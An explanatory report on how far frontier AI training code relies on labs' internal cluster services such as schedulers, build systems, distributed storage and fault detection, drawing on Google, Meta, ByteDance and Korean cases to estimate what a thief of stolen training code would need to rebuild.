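# How far frontier AI training code depends on a lab's internal cluster services

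## What training code needs from the cluster around it

Training code defines an AI model, feeds it data and trains it across many chips. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, usually trains on thousands of GPUs (processors that do the arithmetic of machine learning) at once. The machines that hold these GPUs form a cluster. The company that runs the cluster also runs software on it that builds programs, assigns machines, stores data, saves training progress, finds broken hardware and reports on all of this. Training code uses these internal cluster services throughout a run, and engineers write it for one company's versions of them.

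Training code's dependence on a lab's internal cluster services matters if someone steals the code, because a thief who copies the training repository gets the programs without the services. The dependence affects how much of the code would fail, how badly the rest would run, and how long it would take to replace the missing services.

Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that independent security researchers gained access in July 2026 to a private OpenAI repository named "Monorepo". (A monorepo is a single repository that holds most of a company's code, with projects importing one another directly.) People familiar with OpenAI's architecture said it holds the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers proposed only one change, to a documentation file, to prove they had access.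 In May, a group called TeamPCP had advertised about 450 repositories from the French lab Mistral, about 5 GB in total, for $25,000. According to TechRadar's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026), Mistral said the attackers had reached only certain non-core repositories. Neither episode shows whether the code would run outside the lab that wrote it. Nobody appears to have published a test of a stolen frontier repository, so the evidence has to come from related cases.

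### Hard and soft dependencies

A dependency is anything outside a program that the program relies on. A dependency is hard if the code can't build or start without it, and soft if the code still runs without it but wastes time or compute. This distinction has little to do with how sophisticated the dependency is, so a trivial internal package can be hard and a fault-detection system that took a team years to write can be soft.

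Two documents let us follow a job through a real cluster. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) measures how training jobs start at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a smaller Korean cluster of 63 machines and 504 GPUs, where five organizations cooperated to train Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, in late 2025. The Korean team's difficulties are informative because they arose even though much of its training software came from public projects such as PyTorch rather than one company's private codebase.

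### From source code to a running job

Training code first needs the build system, which turns source code and its dependencies into runnable programs. In a monorepo, a training program can import libraries from all over the company, under names that only the company's own build tools resolve. A thief who has the training directory but lacks either those libraries or the build tool gets code that does not compile or that stops at its first import, so this is a hard dependency. ByteDance's build produces container images of 25 to 40 GB, which are packaged file systems that hold the program and most of the libraries it uses. Someone who took the images along with the source could skip much of this step.

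Next the job needs a scheduler, which decides which machines run it, starts it, and restarts it after a failure. Unlike many other workloads, a large training job needs all its machines at the same time. Lablup explains that a 60-machine job given only some of its machines would deadlock while the chips tried to set up communication with one another. Its scheduler therefore either grants the whole request or leaves it all in the queue. Code that submits its jobs through a company's private scheduler cannot start without it, so this too is a hard dependency. It may be a shallow one, because an engineer with a fixed set of machines can start the processes by hand, and public schedulers exist.

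Small problems can stop a training job at launch. Each machine fetches the container image, then installs any packages the image lacks. ByteDance's engineers deliberately leave out packages whose right version depends on the machine, or that they update too often to rebuild the image each time. The machines then run health checks and start background programs for monitoring. Li and colleagues found that this setup stage took 100 to 300 seconds, longer than any other part of startup that occupied GPUs. In one job on 2,016 GPUs, 252 machines requested the same internal Python package at once. The package server throttled the requests, some downloads failed, and the entire job terminated before training began.

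That incident is the clearest published example of a hard dependency. Failed downloads stopped the job even though the package existed and the job was running on the company's own cluster. Outside ByteDance, the job could not have reached the server at all.

Once running, the program has to load its data and, if it is resuming, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state). Both are normally kept in distributed storage, a file system spread over many servers. On one ByteDance job with 11,520 GPUs, loading the checkpoint took 3 minutes 13 seconds and setting up the data loader took 18.5 seconds. On a second job, which trained a model on images as well as text, the checkpoint took over 10 minutes and the data loader over 5. If the code contains paths and client libraries for a private storage system, it fails at this point on a cluster without that system until somebody rewrites those parts.

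Rewriting the paths may get a job started without making it usable. When the Korean team scaled up to 60 machines, startup took more than 8 hours instead of a few minutes. The application was meant to read large files in sequence, but the storage system received many small random reads, which overwhelmed the part of it that tracks where files are. The problem had not appeared in tests on two to four machines. The engineers split the data files so that each process read its own, changed how the storage system deleted files and read ahead, and got startup below 8 minutes. A thief who moves training code onto unfamiliar storage could meet the same problem, and a small trial would not reveal it.

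Chips start communicating during launch and exchange partial results at every training step, because each holds only part of the model or part of the data. According to *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating failures in such runs, some ways of dividing the work combine results across all chips in a group, while others pass them along a chain or send each piece of text to whichever chip holds the relevant part of the model. NVIDIA's public communication library, NCCL, handles this communication at both ByteDance and the Korean cluster, so a thief with NVIDIA hardware would not have to write a replacement. The tuning is harder to transfer. When Solar Open's training was scaled from 16 to 60 machines, throughput fell 22%, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, and engineers had to change how they split the model across machines to recover it. Settings chosen for one lab's network may perform poorly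 on another, even though the code will still run.

### Keeping the run going

A long training run also has to recover from hardware failures. *SCOUT* divides recovery into three stages: saving checkpoints, diagnosing the failure, and restarting. Each stage depends on a different cluster service.

Solar Open's main training phase saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours, with each machine writing around 20 GB to shared storage. If the code saves through a private storage client that the thief lacks, the save raises an error and the job crashes hours after it seemed to start successfully, unless somebody switches saving off. With saving off, the run continues until the first serious failure and then has to start over. Lablup counted 14 downtimes in 55 days, about one every four days. Checkpoint storage is therefore effectively a hard dependency for a run that lasts months, even though it looks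 like a soft one in a test that lasts an afternoon.

Fault detection is the software that notices failing, slow or silently wrong machines and removes them. Noticing a failure is fairly easy, but locating it is harder. *Mycroft* (2025), which describes a system for tracing communication between chips, reports that one fault quickly spreads to the whole cluster because every chip is waiting for every other. The system could therefore detect trouble by watching no more than ten processes out of tens of thousands. But the spread also hides the fault's origin, since healthy and broken machines stall together. On the Korean cluster, 10 of 21 machine failures came with a GPU driver error code that identified the machine and the time. The other 11 came without one, which made them hard to locate automatically.

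Slow machines are harder to detect than dead ones because they may produce no error. Lablup's operators had no speed measurements for each training step, and they found slow machines only by noticing that one session ran at a different pace from another. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a job. A lab that has run its cluster for a year has a formal or informal list of such machines. The list is not in the training repository, and it would be useless on other hardware.

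People can restart failed jobs by hand, but recovery may take longer. Lablup found that 33.3% of automatic retry sequences succeeded, compared with 12.5% of manual recoveries, and that median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. This comparison is tentative, because it includes only 12 automatic sequences and operators may have handled the more stubborn failures by hand. Jobs also restart far more often than hardware faults alone would suggest. One ByteDance job on 4,864 GPUs went through 26 full startups in 21 hours, 10 of them for debugging. A team adapting stolen code would need to debug often and would face the startup delay each time.

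Monitoring supports all of these services. The Korean cluster collected about 751 kinds of measurement from its machines every 30 seconds. Training can run without these measurements, but the engineers found the cause of the 8-hour startup only by putting measurements from the application, scheduler, network and storage on one timeline. People from several of the five organizations took part in the diagnosis.

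### Why "how much fails" has three answers

One could measure the damage from losing a lab's internal services by the share of lines or files that call one, the share of jobs that still start, or the share of compute that those jobs waste. These measures can give very different results for the same repository.

In a hypothetical repository of 10,000 files, 500 (5%) call internal services. Those 500 include all 40 launch programs, because each one imports the company's scheduler library. On another cluster, the other 95% of the files would be as good as before, but no job would start. The share of compute wasted would be undefined, because nothing would be running.

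Now suppose that two engineers write a replacement for the scheduler library, and put empty functions in place of the calls to fault detection. Every job starts. By the second measure the problem has gone from total to nil, though the engineers have touched only a sliver of the code. What remains shows up in the third measure, and the useful quantity there is effective training time: the share of elapsed time spent on training progress that is kept. If the lab manages 90% and the thief 60% (also invented figures), then on the same chips at the same speed the thief's run takes

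0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5 times as long.

That is expensive, but it is a long way from code that does not work.

The example also shows how a soft dependency can become a hard one by accident. Training can proceed without monitoring, but if a launch program imports the monitoring library on its first line, a missing library stops the job just as a missing scheduler would. The number of broken imports is a poor guide to the work ahead, because an engineer can often fix this kind of failure by deleting a line or supplying a dummy library, but can't fix a storage system that is too slow for 60 machines that way.

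Labs waste compute too, so the third measure must count only what a thief wastes beyond what the lab does. Li and colleagues report that startup delays alone wasted more than 4,700 GPU-hours in a single day on one ByteDance cluster, even with all of the company's own services in place. That is equivalent to leaving about 196 GPUs idle for the whole day.

Rebuild time puts the three measures on one scale. It is the time from obtaining the code to running it on other infrastructure at a stated scale and a stated effective training time. Both conditions matter. Getting the code to run on four machines might take days, and the Korean case suggests that doing so would reveal little about running it on sixty, let alone thousands.

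### Two views of what the dependence is worth

Dependence on internal services may protect a lab by making stolen code of little use to a thief who lacks the engineers and infrastructure to run it, or it may only delay a capable thief. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organization RAND, provides material for both views. It examines how labs might protect what it calls algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It draws on a literature scan and on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, so its claims about this dependence are informed judgments rather than measurements.

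Their remark that large and complex innovations are "inherently harder to steal" than small ones gives the protective view some support. Their example is a complete custom training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. But this argument is about taking the code, not running it. It is also weaker when someone copies a repository than when someone leaks details in conversation. Nobody can memorize 50,000 lines, but at 40 characters a line they take up 2 MB, less than many photographs.

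Their more relevant argument is that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to an actor with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. They do not list cluster services among these resources, but these could reasonably be added, since a thief needs either equivalent services or the engineers to write them. This need may well prevent a small criminal group from using the recipe. But as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a thief who cannot use an insight can pass it or sell it to somebody who can.

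The argument that a thief would only be delayed starts from that better-equipped recipient. The RAND researchers argue that an insight, unlike a set of model weights, can serve for several generations of models and be "adapted to the adversary's own infrastructure". A rival lab or state program that trains large models already has a scheduler, storage and a way to find broken machines. Its engineers would have to translate the stolen code, or extract the valuable parts and rewrite them for their own system, and might never try to run the original. The researchers' example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had learned the method before its publication could have applied it to every model they trained afterwards, without the inventors' cluster.

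A reader can learn insights of this sort from code without running it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details behind many company projects. However, some insights are harder to transfer to another cluster than others. The RAND list includes techniques for distributing training over many machines and for saving memory, and code of this type is probably more tailored to one company's hardware and network than a rule for filtering data is.

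RAND's researchers explicitly decline to quantify the value of a theft, and refer to a forecasting study that takes a more numerical approach, Dean (2025), *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario. Dean's numbers concern access to secrets, not the value of a theft. He sets his security levels by whether an attacker can obtain 1 KB of the most important 10 KB of text, whether code or plain language, that a lab has produced in the past month. He also estimates that around 1,000 employees have broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. He does not discuss what it would take to run a stolen codebase. A kilobyte is less than a page, enough for an idea and a few settings, and using that much hardly depends on the cluster services. If Dean is right about where the value lies, the training code's dependence on those services protects very little.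 It would matter more against a thief who wants the whole pipeline, with its years of accumulated engineering.

Both views are consistent with a recipient needing resources, and the disagreement is mostly about time. RAND's researchers define an insight's shelf life as how long it stays valuable before others discover it independently or something better replaces it, and they say this ranges from weeks to years. A six-month rebuild would destroy most of the value of a trick that competitors were about to find, but would be a minor problem for a method that stayed secret for three years.

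## Google: training code written for Blaze, Borg and Colossus

Google has published detailed accounts of the services its training code relies on. The most relevant here are Blaze, which builds programs, Borg, which runs them on the company's machines, and Colossus, which stores their files. In 2015, Google replaced a training system so dependent on its internal services that the company could hardly share research code written for it.

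### Blaze and the single repository

Most of Google's code sits in one monorepo. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) reports that, as of January 2015, the repository held about two billion lines of code in nine million source files, shared by more than 25,000 developers. Each file's path identifies it across the whole company.

Blaze finds code by its path from the top of Google's repository. Suppose a training program uses a library that reads compressed text. In most public projects, the program's build file would name a package to download. At Google, it would list something like //storage/text:reader (an invented example), which means the "reader" component in the directory storage/text. Blaze reads the build file in that directory, follows the paths it lists, and continues until it has everything the program needs. If a directory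 is missing, the build stops.

Copying a developer's working folder would not capture all of these directories, because most Google developers use a tool that displays the entire repository as if it were on their machine but stores only the files they have changed. An average workspace holds fewer than ten files.

Nobody has published how many directories a frontier training program depends on, but the number is probably larger than it has to be. Potvin and Levenberg write that adding a dependency is so easy that teams often don't consider what else it pulls in, and that Google has built tools to find dependencies that a program barely uses or doesn't use. Some of the missing directories would therefore break the build even though training never runs their code, and an engineer could delete the references to them.

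Taking the whole repository would solve the problem of missing paths. Its two billion lines come to about 80 GB at 40 characters a line, which fits on a cheap external drive. In 2015, every full-time Google engineer could see over 99% of the files. But Google logged every read and could restrict access to important configuration files and files containing business-critical algorithms. Those figures are more than a decade old, and code for training frontier models is an obvious candidate for restriction.

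A thief with the right directories would not need Blaze. Google has released a subset of its build system as Bazel, which resolves the same kind of path and reads build files in much the same format. Bazel lacks the code those paths point to, the distributed servers on which Google builds and tests, and any build rules that exist only inside the company. The servers mainly affect build speed, but an engineer would have to rewrite the missing rules.

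Replacing missing libraries with public ones can create version conflicts. Google avoids these by keeping only one version of each public library in the monorepo, and all of its code has to work with that version. An outsider who downloads replacements may find that two of them need different versions of a third. Writing a substitute for an internal library is also difficult. Potvin and Levenberg report that because Google's developers can read one another's code, they sometimes rely on details of a library that its developers never meant to guarantee. A substitute that reproduces all of the library's intended behavior could still break the programs that use it.

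### Borg and Kubernetes

Borg, Google's scheduler, runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015, *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*). A job consists of one or more tasks, all running the same program. Users describe most jobs in BCL, a configuration language written by Google. They can specify how many tasks to start, how much memory each needs, which machines are acceptable and how important the job is. BCL has about 230 parameters and allows calculations, so some settings can be calculated from the environment the file runs in. By 2015 Google had tens of millions of lines of BCL.

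Public schedulers can't parse BCL, but an engineer can read a launch file, work out what the job needs, and write the same request for another scheduler. Many of Borg's features exist because thousands of applications compete for the same machines. These include priorities, quotas that users buy months ahead, and rules about which jobs may displace others. A thief who runs one training job on a dedicated cluster needs none of these features.

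Other ties to Borg are inside the running program, where they are harder to see. Tasks have to find one another even though Borg may move them between machines. Borg therefore gives each task a permanent name and writes the task's current machine and port number to Chubby, a highly available store for small files. Google's software for calls between programs looks the name up there. In Verma and colleagues' example, the fiftieth task of a job called "jfoo" has the address 50.jfoo.ubar.cc.borg.google.com. These names do not resolve outside Google, so tasks that rely on them cannot find each other to train a model together.

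Almost every Borg task also contains a small web server that publishes the task's health and thousands of performance measurements. Borg checks this server and restarts any task that answers slowly or reports an error. On another cluster, the task would still publish this information, but nothing would read it or restart the task if it hung. Training would otherwise continue, so this is a soft dependency.

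Some parts of Google's setup would carry over to another cluster. Borg can warn a task before killing it to make room for another, which gives the task time to save its state. This warning arrives about 80% of the time and is an ordinary Linux signal, which any scheduler can send. Google also builds libraries into each compiled program, so the program doesn't have to find them on the machine where it runs. A thief who took compiled programs along with the source would have fewer missing libraries to replace, although the programs would still try to connect to Chubby when they started.

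Kubernetes, the best-known public scheduler for containers, came out of Google's experience with Borg. Kubernetes' *Borg* (2015) states that Kubernetes "traces its lineage directly from Borg", and many Kubernetes developers had worked on Borg. Kubernetes can run on a company's own machines or on rented ones. Its basic unit is the pod, a group of containers that always run together on one machine, and Borg has a similar grouping. Kubernetes also gives a changing set of pods one lasting name so that other programs can find them, which is much of what Borg's naming system does.

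Kubernetes descends from Borg but is not a drop-in replacement, because its designers deliberately changed some of the features that Borg programs depend on. All the Borg tasks on a machine share one network address, so each task has to declare how many ports it needs and use the ones Borg assigns at startup. Kubernetes gives every pod its own address and lets the program choose its ports. It also replaced Borg's built-in job unit with labels that users can combine as they like, because Borg's users had found the job too rigid. Someone who moves a training program from Borg to Kubernetes has to supply the port numbers the program expects and rebuild the job out of labels. They also have to make sure that all the machines start at once, because a pod guarantees this only for containers on a single machine.

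The tools around Borg are harder to reproduce than the scheduler itself. Burns, Grant and colleagues (2016) recall in *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* that Google's teams built "a broad ecosystem of tools and services" for it. One shows users the state of their jobs and keeps detailed logs. Another records every submission, every task event and the resources each task used, and engineers search these records when something has gone wrong. Verma and colleagues wrote that finding the cause of a failure could be hard even with these tools. Kubernetes shipped with public tools for some of this work, but a thief would have to set them up and learn to read them while the stolen code was failing most often.

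### Colossus and the services beneath other services

Colossus is the successor to the Google File System, the company's first large distributed storage system. A program can open a file by the same path from any machine with access to it. Borg depends on this when it moves work between machines. If a machine fails and Borg restarts its task on another, the task can open the same training data and checkpoint without anyone copying them.

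The code may contain little that refers to storage. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) describes the training framework that Google released that year, in which a program receives a list of file names, reads examples from those files, and periodically saves the model's values to permanent storage such as a distributed file system. In such a program, the dependence on Colossus is limited to the file names and the library that opens them. Colossus has no public version, but other distributed file systems also offer paths that work from any machine. Changing the names and the library might take days. Making the replacement fast enough is a separate problem, as the Korean cluster's slow startup showed.

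A thief might also try to take the services. Linwei Ding, for example, stole documents about Google's cluster software. But Google's services depend on one another, much as training code depends on them. Verma and colleagues note that the company's distributed storage systems run on Borg. Borg uses Chubby, and the monorepo is stored in Spanner, a Google database that spans many data centres. To get a stolen copy of one service to work, a thief would first have to find or replace several others. For most thieves, adapting the training code to public software would be less work than getting Google's services to run.

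### Fault handling on TPU clusters

Google trains its largest models on clusters of TPUs, its own machine-learning chips, and has added services to Borg that keep these clusters working. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah et al., 2024) describes these services for a cluster of 4,096 chips in 1,024 machines. The chips are grouped into cubes of 64, and optical switches can connect any set of cubes. A job can therefore use whichever cubes are healthy, even if they are not adjacent.

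A user who starts a large job specifies an arrangement of chips. Borg picks a set of cubes, and a service called Pod Manager sets the switches to connect them. Before the user's program starts, each machine runs a small sample workload to check that hardware and software work together, and compares hardware measurements with acceptable values. If a machine fails, Borg tries other machines. A library called libtpunet, which runs inside the user's job, then confirms how the chips are connected and works out the routes between them.

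During training, a program called healthd monitors the chips and network links on every machine and reports serious problems to Borg. Borg notifies the job, which saves a fresh checkpoint if it can. Borg then puts the job back in the queue, and the job resumes from its latest checkpoint once Borg has found healthy machines. The broken hardware goes through a repair process that starts with automatic diagnosis and involves a technician if necessary.

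On an average day, 0.08% of the machines in a cluster failed. For 1,024 machines, that is about 0.8 failures a day, or one every 29 hours. Among the 48 optical switches in a cluster, one failed about every 52 days, but a single switch can affect every cube. Google routed data around the broken links. In tests on nine workloads, this made each training step between 0.5% and 8.6% slower, and 2.6% slower for the one large language model among them. Zu and colleagues report that the clusters were available 99.98% of the time, but this figure measures access to the machines, and a job can still lose progress while its cluster is available.

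Very little of this is in the training code. Borg, Pod Manager and healthd all run outside the job, so a copy of the repository's training directories would probably not include them. The exception is libtpunet, which sets up the network and notifies Borg when a link or chip fails. A thief with GPUs would have to remove libtpunet and the request for a particular arrangement of TPUs, and use NVIDIA's communication library instead. They would not need Pod Manager, since their cluster would not have the switches it manages. But machines also fail in large GPU clusters, so they would need replacements for healthd and the checks before launch, and the stolen code would be little help in writing them.

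Google used spare hardware in the same way when it trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models. HackerNoon's *Gemini*, which reprints Google's description, calls machine failures "commonplace" at that scale. Google kept a few cubes in each 4,096-chip cluster free as standbys and for maintenance, and the switches could rearrange the cubes in about 10 seconds. This kind of recovery needs idle machines as well as software. A thief with barely enough chips for the run would have to wait for repairs or change how the code divides the model to fit on fewer chips.

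A more recent account covers Google's whole collection of TPUs for internal work. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, separate two kinds of lost time. Scheduling goodput falls when a job lacks some of the machines it needs. Runtime goodput is the share of the remaining time that produces progress saved in a checkpoint. Multiplying them gives something close to effective training time. With scheduling goodput of 95% and an invented runtime goodput of 90%, the result would be

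0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or about 86%.

Google reports scheduling goodput above 95% for jobs of every size. It published only relative changes in runtime goodput, the share of a job's running time that produces saved progress, so outsiders cannot calculate Google's share or how far below it a thief running the stolen code would fall.

The two measures also help show which of Google's improvements a thief would get. Wongpanich and colleagues attribute the high scheduling figure to the scheduler's practice of interrupting medium-sized jobs rather than the very largest ones, because restarting the largest wastes so much computing time. A thief who took only the training code would not get this rule, which is part of the scheduler, but would not need it to run a single job. Runtime goodput improved partly because some jobs now save checkpoints without stopping the chips. Common public frameworks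 often include this technique, so a thief could use it even if the stolen code did not contain it.

Google's training code could become harder to separate from its cluster services. Zu and colleagues planned to let a job survive a failure by copying its state straight to a standby cube, without writing a checkpoint first. Google would have to change Borg, libtpunet and Pathways, the system that coordinates a training program across many chips. A training program that relied on this feature would depend more on the scheduler than one that simply stops and restarts.

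### DistBelief and TensorFlow

Google has publicly separated its training code from its internal infrastructure once. DistBelief, developed in 2011, was its first system for training neural networks across many machines. More than 50 teams at Google and its sister companies used it to put neural networks into products, including Search, Translate and YouTube. In November 2015, Dean and Monga (2015) announced its successor, TensorFlow, and listed DistBelief's problems. DistBelief worked only for neural networks, was difficult to configure, and was "tightly coupled to Google's internal infrastructure", which made it nearly impossible to share research code with outsiders. Google Health later gave a similar reason for not releasing the training code of a medical model.

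Google wrote TensorFlow as a new system and released that rather than a cleaned-up DistBelief. It isn't clear when the work started, so the four years or so between DistBelief and the release are only a loose upper limit on how long it took. It must have taken less time than that, because dozens of internal users had already switched to TensorFlow by November 2015.

The order in which Google released TensorFlow's parts suggests that the dependence lay in the code for training across machines. Google had two internal versions, one for a single machine and one for many. Abadi and colleagues write that the two shared most of their code, but that the version for many machines ran as a set of jobs under a cluster scheduler, which at Google meant Borg. Google released the single-machine version first and added training across machines five months later, in version 0.8, in April 2016.

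Those five months are the closest thing in this case to a measured rebuild time, but they are weak evidence. Google has not said how many people worked on the change, whether they started before November, or whether they could have finished sooner if it had been urgent. The engineers had also designed TensorFlow to be portable from the start. A thief would be working on code that wasn't designed to be portable, without being able to ask the people who wrote it.

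The public version of TensorFlow kept some of Borg's terms. It refers to a chip by a name such as /job:worker/task:17, where "job" is Borg's term for a group of processes and "task" is its term for one process in that group. At Google, Borg starts the tasks and keeps track of where they are. In the public version, the user supplied a list of network addresses for each job. A text file could therefore replace one of Borg's services for a few machines. But the list does not update itself when a machine fails, so on thousands of machines somebody has to write software to maintain it.

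TensorFlow had only basic failure handling. It detected a failure when communication between two machines broke down or a process did not answer a regular check. It then stopped the whole computation and restarted it from the last checkpoint. At Google, other services identified the broken part and selected a healthy machine to take over, but Google did not release those services with TensorFlow. Anyone who downloaded it got a complete training framework but had to provide their own cluster management.

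Google rewrote DistBelief even though everyone who had written it was available to adapt it. This is limited evidence that a thief would struggle to adapt similar code, because DistBelief's coupling to Google's internal services was only one reason for the rewrite. Google's *Computer Systems for Machine Learning* says that DistBelief met most of its researchers' goals except flexibility and letting outsiders reproduce results. The new system gave researchers a more flexible way to describe models, which could express almost any computation and not just the usual kinds of neural network. Google would have had grounds for this change even if DistBelief had run anywhere. It also wanted a system that would work on phones as well as in data centres, and that outsiders could install. A thief needs only to get one program running on one cluster, which is a much smaller job.

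The case shows that the people who knew DistBelief best considered its dependence on internal services a serious defect. Nobody seems to have tried removing that dependence, so it is unclear whether doing so would have taken more work than starting again. Much of Google's training code now uses frameworks that anyone can download, including TensorFlow and its newer JAX. A thief who stole such code today would already have a layer of software that, in 2011, existed only inside Google.

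Google's account of moving its models from DistBelief to TensorFlow is more useful for judging a theft, because a capable thief might also leave the old system behind and rebuild the valuable part on another. The main example is Inception, a model that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It had 13.6 million learned parameters and consisted of 36,000 operations in TensorFlow. Abadi and colleagues say that assembling these correctly was challenging, even after they had written all the mathematical functions the model needed. Mistakes were hard to see because training involves chance and a faulty model may look normal for hours. After the port, Inception trained six times as fast as it had on DistBelief.

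The engineers found many of the mistakes by comparing the two systems. They switched learning off and checked that both gave the same measure of error, which exposed a fault in how the new version set its starting values. They ran sections of the model on both systems to see how far the results differed. They also got the single-machine version to match before they looked for bugs in the distributed one. A thief who cannot get the stolen code to run has no working original to compare with. Stolen training logs or a checkpoint could partly make up for that, since they record what the error should be at a given point in training. With only the source code, the thief might end up with a model that trains without error messages but performs worse than the lab's, and have no easy way to find out why.

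## Meta: the services behind the Llama 3 training run

Meta's training code relies on an in-house scheduler and storage, much as Google's does. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports effective training time above 90% for a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained with these services on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Meta also released the logbook of an earlier run, OPT-175B, in which engineers working on rented machines did by hand much of what automated services did for Llama 3. Comparing the two runs allows a rough estimate of how much compute a thief would waste without those services.

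Meta trained the first two generations of Llama on a research cluster and moved to its production clusters for the third. Llama 3's training program relied on MAST, Meta's scheduler; Tectonic, its distributed storage system; and NCCLX, its modified version of NVIDIA's communication library. The move suggests that Meta's engineers could move training from one set of services to another, but the company hasn't reported how much code they rewrote or how long the work took.

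### What MAST does for a job

*MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheduler for all machine-learning training in Meta's private cloud, which had tens of regions (groups of nearby data centres), millions of machines and tens of thousands of GPUs. A user submits a job without saying where it should run. A global scheduler keeps one queue for the whole company and picks the next job by priority. Regional schedulers search for suitable machines in every region that holds the job's data, and MAST chooses the best of their plans. A cluster manager then starts the programs and monitors their health.

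All parts of the job start together. MAST places them in the same rack if possible, or otherwise in the same cluster, data centre or region. If a machine breaks, the cluster manager restarts the job on a replacement, and the job resumes from its last checkpoint. A separate service reserves machines in advance for training, including spares for failures, and revises the reservations about every 30 minutes. Quick recovery depends partly on idle hardware, as it does on Google's TPU clusters.

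MAST also moves data between regions. Every day, a program called Tetris decides which regions should hold which tables of Meta's data warehouse, because a training job has to read all its tables from its own region. The extra copies increase storage use by 75% to 125%, which Choudhury and colleagues consider worthwhile given the price of GPUs. Their example is a table of user activity that grows daily. Meta has not said whether Llama's training text was stored in the warehouse. If it was, the training code may request data by table name, and a thief would have to rewrite that part to read ordinary files.

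A thief with one cluster and one job would not need most of MAST, just as they would not need Borg's quotas and priorities. Before MAST, high-priority demand for GPUs in the most overloaded region was 2.63 times the supply, and MAST reduced this ratio to 0.98. The project began in 2020, but the years Meta spent on it are a poor guide to how long a rebuild would take, because a thief needs only the simultaneous start, the restart on a spare machine and sensible placement.

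Placement is the easiest of these to overlook, because the training code can depend on it without containing any reference to it. On the Llama 3 cluster, each rack held 16 GPUs, 192 racks formed a pod of 3,072, and eight pods formed the cluster. Machines within a pod could all communicate at full speed, but the links between pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed to do the same across pods. A job on 16,384 GPUs needs at least six pods, so it has to use those links.

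Meta's engineers therefore divided the model so that the GPUs exchanging the most data usually sat in the same server, while the exchanges that could best tolerate delay crossed the wider network. This works only if the program's numbering of GPUs matches their physical positions. *Scheduler and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (@Scale, 2024), a Meta talk, covers how the company customized MAST to achieve that match. Under a scheduler that assigns machines in arbitrary order, the same code would still train the model but would send heavy traffic over slow links. An engineer could fix this by listing the machines in a better order, but no error message would indicate the problem.

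### Tectonic and NCCLX

Meta designed Tectonic for general use, not for AI. *Facebook’s Tectonic Filesystem* (Pan, Stavrinos and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the company's file system for exabytes of data (an exabyte is a million terabytes). It replaced storage systems that Facebook, as Meta was then called, had built for particular services, and the paper reports that it performed comparably to them. Moving the data warehouse to Tectonic cut the number of warehouse clusters tenfold, according to *Tectonic file system*, a post on Facebook's engineering site.

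Training jobs strain storage mainly because thousands of GPUs write their share of a checkpoint at the same moment. For Llama 3, Meta supplied 240 petabytes of Tectonic storage on 7,500 servers, which could sustain 2 terabytes per second and reach 7 at peak. Checkpoint writes still saturated it for short periods.

Each GPU saved between 1 MB and 4 GB. If all 16,384 had saved the full 4 GB, a checkpoint would have come to about 65.5 TB and taken

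65.5 TB ÷ 2 TB per second ≈ 33 seconds.

If a thief's cluster had storage a twentieth as fast (an invented figure), the same checkpoint would take 11 minutes to write. Both times are upper limits, because many GPUs saved far less than 4 GB. Training can pause for less time than the write takes if the program copies its state into ordinary memory and resumes training while that copy goes to storage. A thief could therefore use software to make up for some of the difference in storage speed.

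NCCLX, Meta's modified version of NVIDIA's public NCCL library, handled communication between GPUs. Meta tuned how it splits and sends data because messages could take tens of microseconds to cross such a large network. It also gave short control messages priority so they wouldn't wait behind bulk data. Since NCCLX is based on NCCL, a thief could probably still train with the ordinary version, but more slowly.

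That loss would not show up in effective training time, which measures the hours spent training but not how much computation the chips do in those hours. Meta measured chip utilization separately. With ordinary text lengths, training used 41% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity on 16,384 GPUs, compared with 43% on 8,192. A thief with a badly tuned network could spend 90% of the elapsed time training and still train much more slowly than Meta did.

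### The 54-day record

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of training. Of these, 47 were planned, for firmware upgrades or operators' changes to the settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, about eight a day.

Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, and GPU memory caused another 72. (The paper gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 of 419 is 35%.) Software bugs caused 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned machine maintenance 32. Six came from silent data corruption, where a chip returns wrong results without reporting an error. Meta attributes about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which a thief running the same code on similar machines would also face.

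The interruptions required "significant manual intervention" only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled the rest. Meta doesn't define "significant", so engineers may have stepped in more often in small ways. It also gives the 90% figure for Llama 3 in general rather than for these 54 days. Still, a team that had to handle eight interruptions a day by hand would need people on duty around the clock, and each stop would leave 16,384 GPUs idle.

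Meta diagnosed failures partly with public software. PyTorch, the framework Meta uses to train its models, includes a "flight recorder" that logs communication between GPUs and shows engineers where a job got stuck. Meta combined these logs with information from inside NCCLX. This helped with failures on the links inside a server, which can freeze a GPU without producing an error code. The software watched for such freezes and stopped waiting after a set time. Meta also built tools that picked out the most suspicious communications when one slow machine held up thousands of GPUs. ByteDance has described this kind of diagnosis in more detail.

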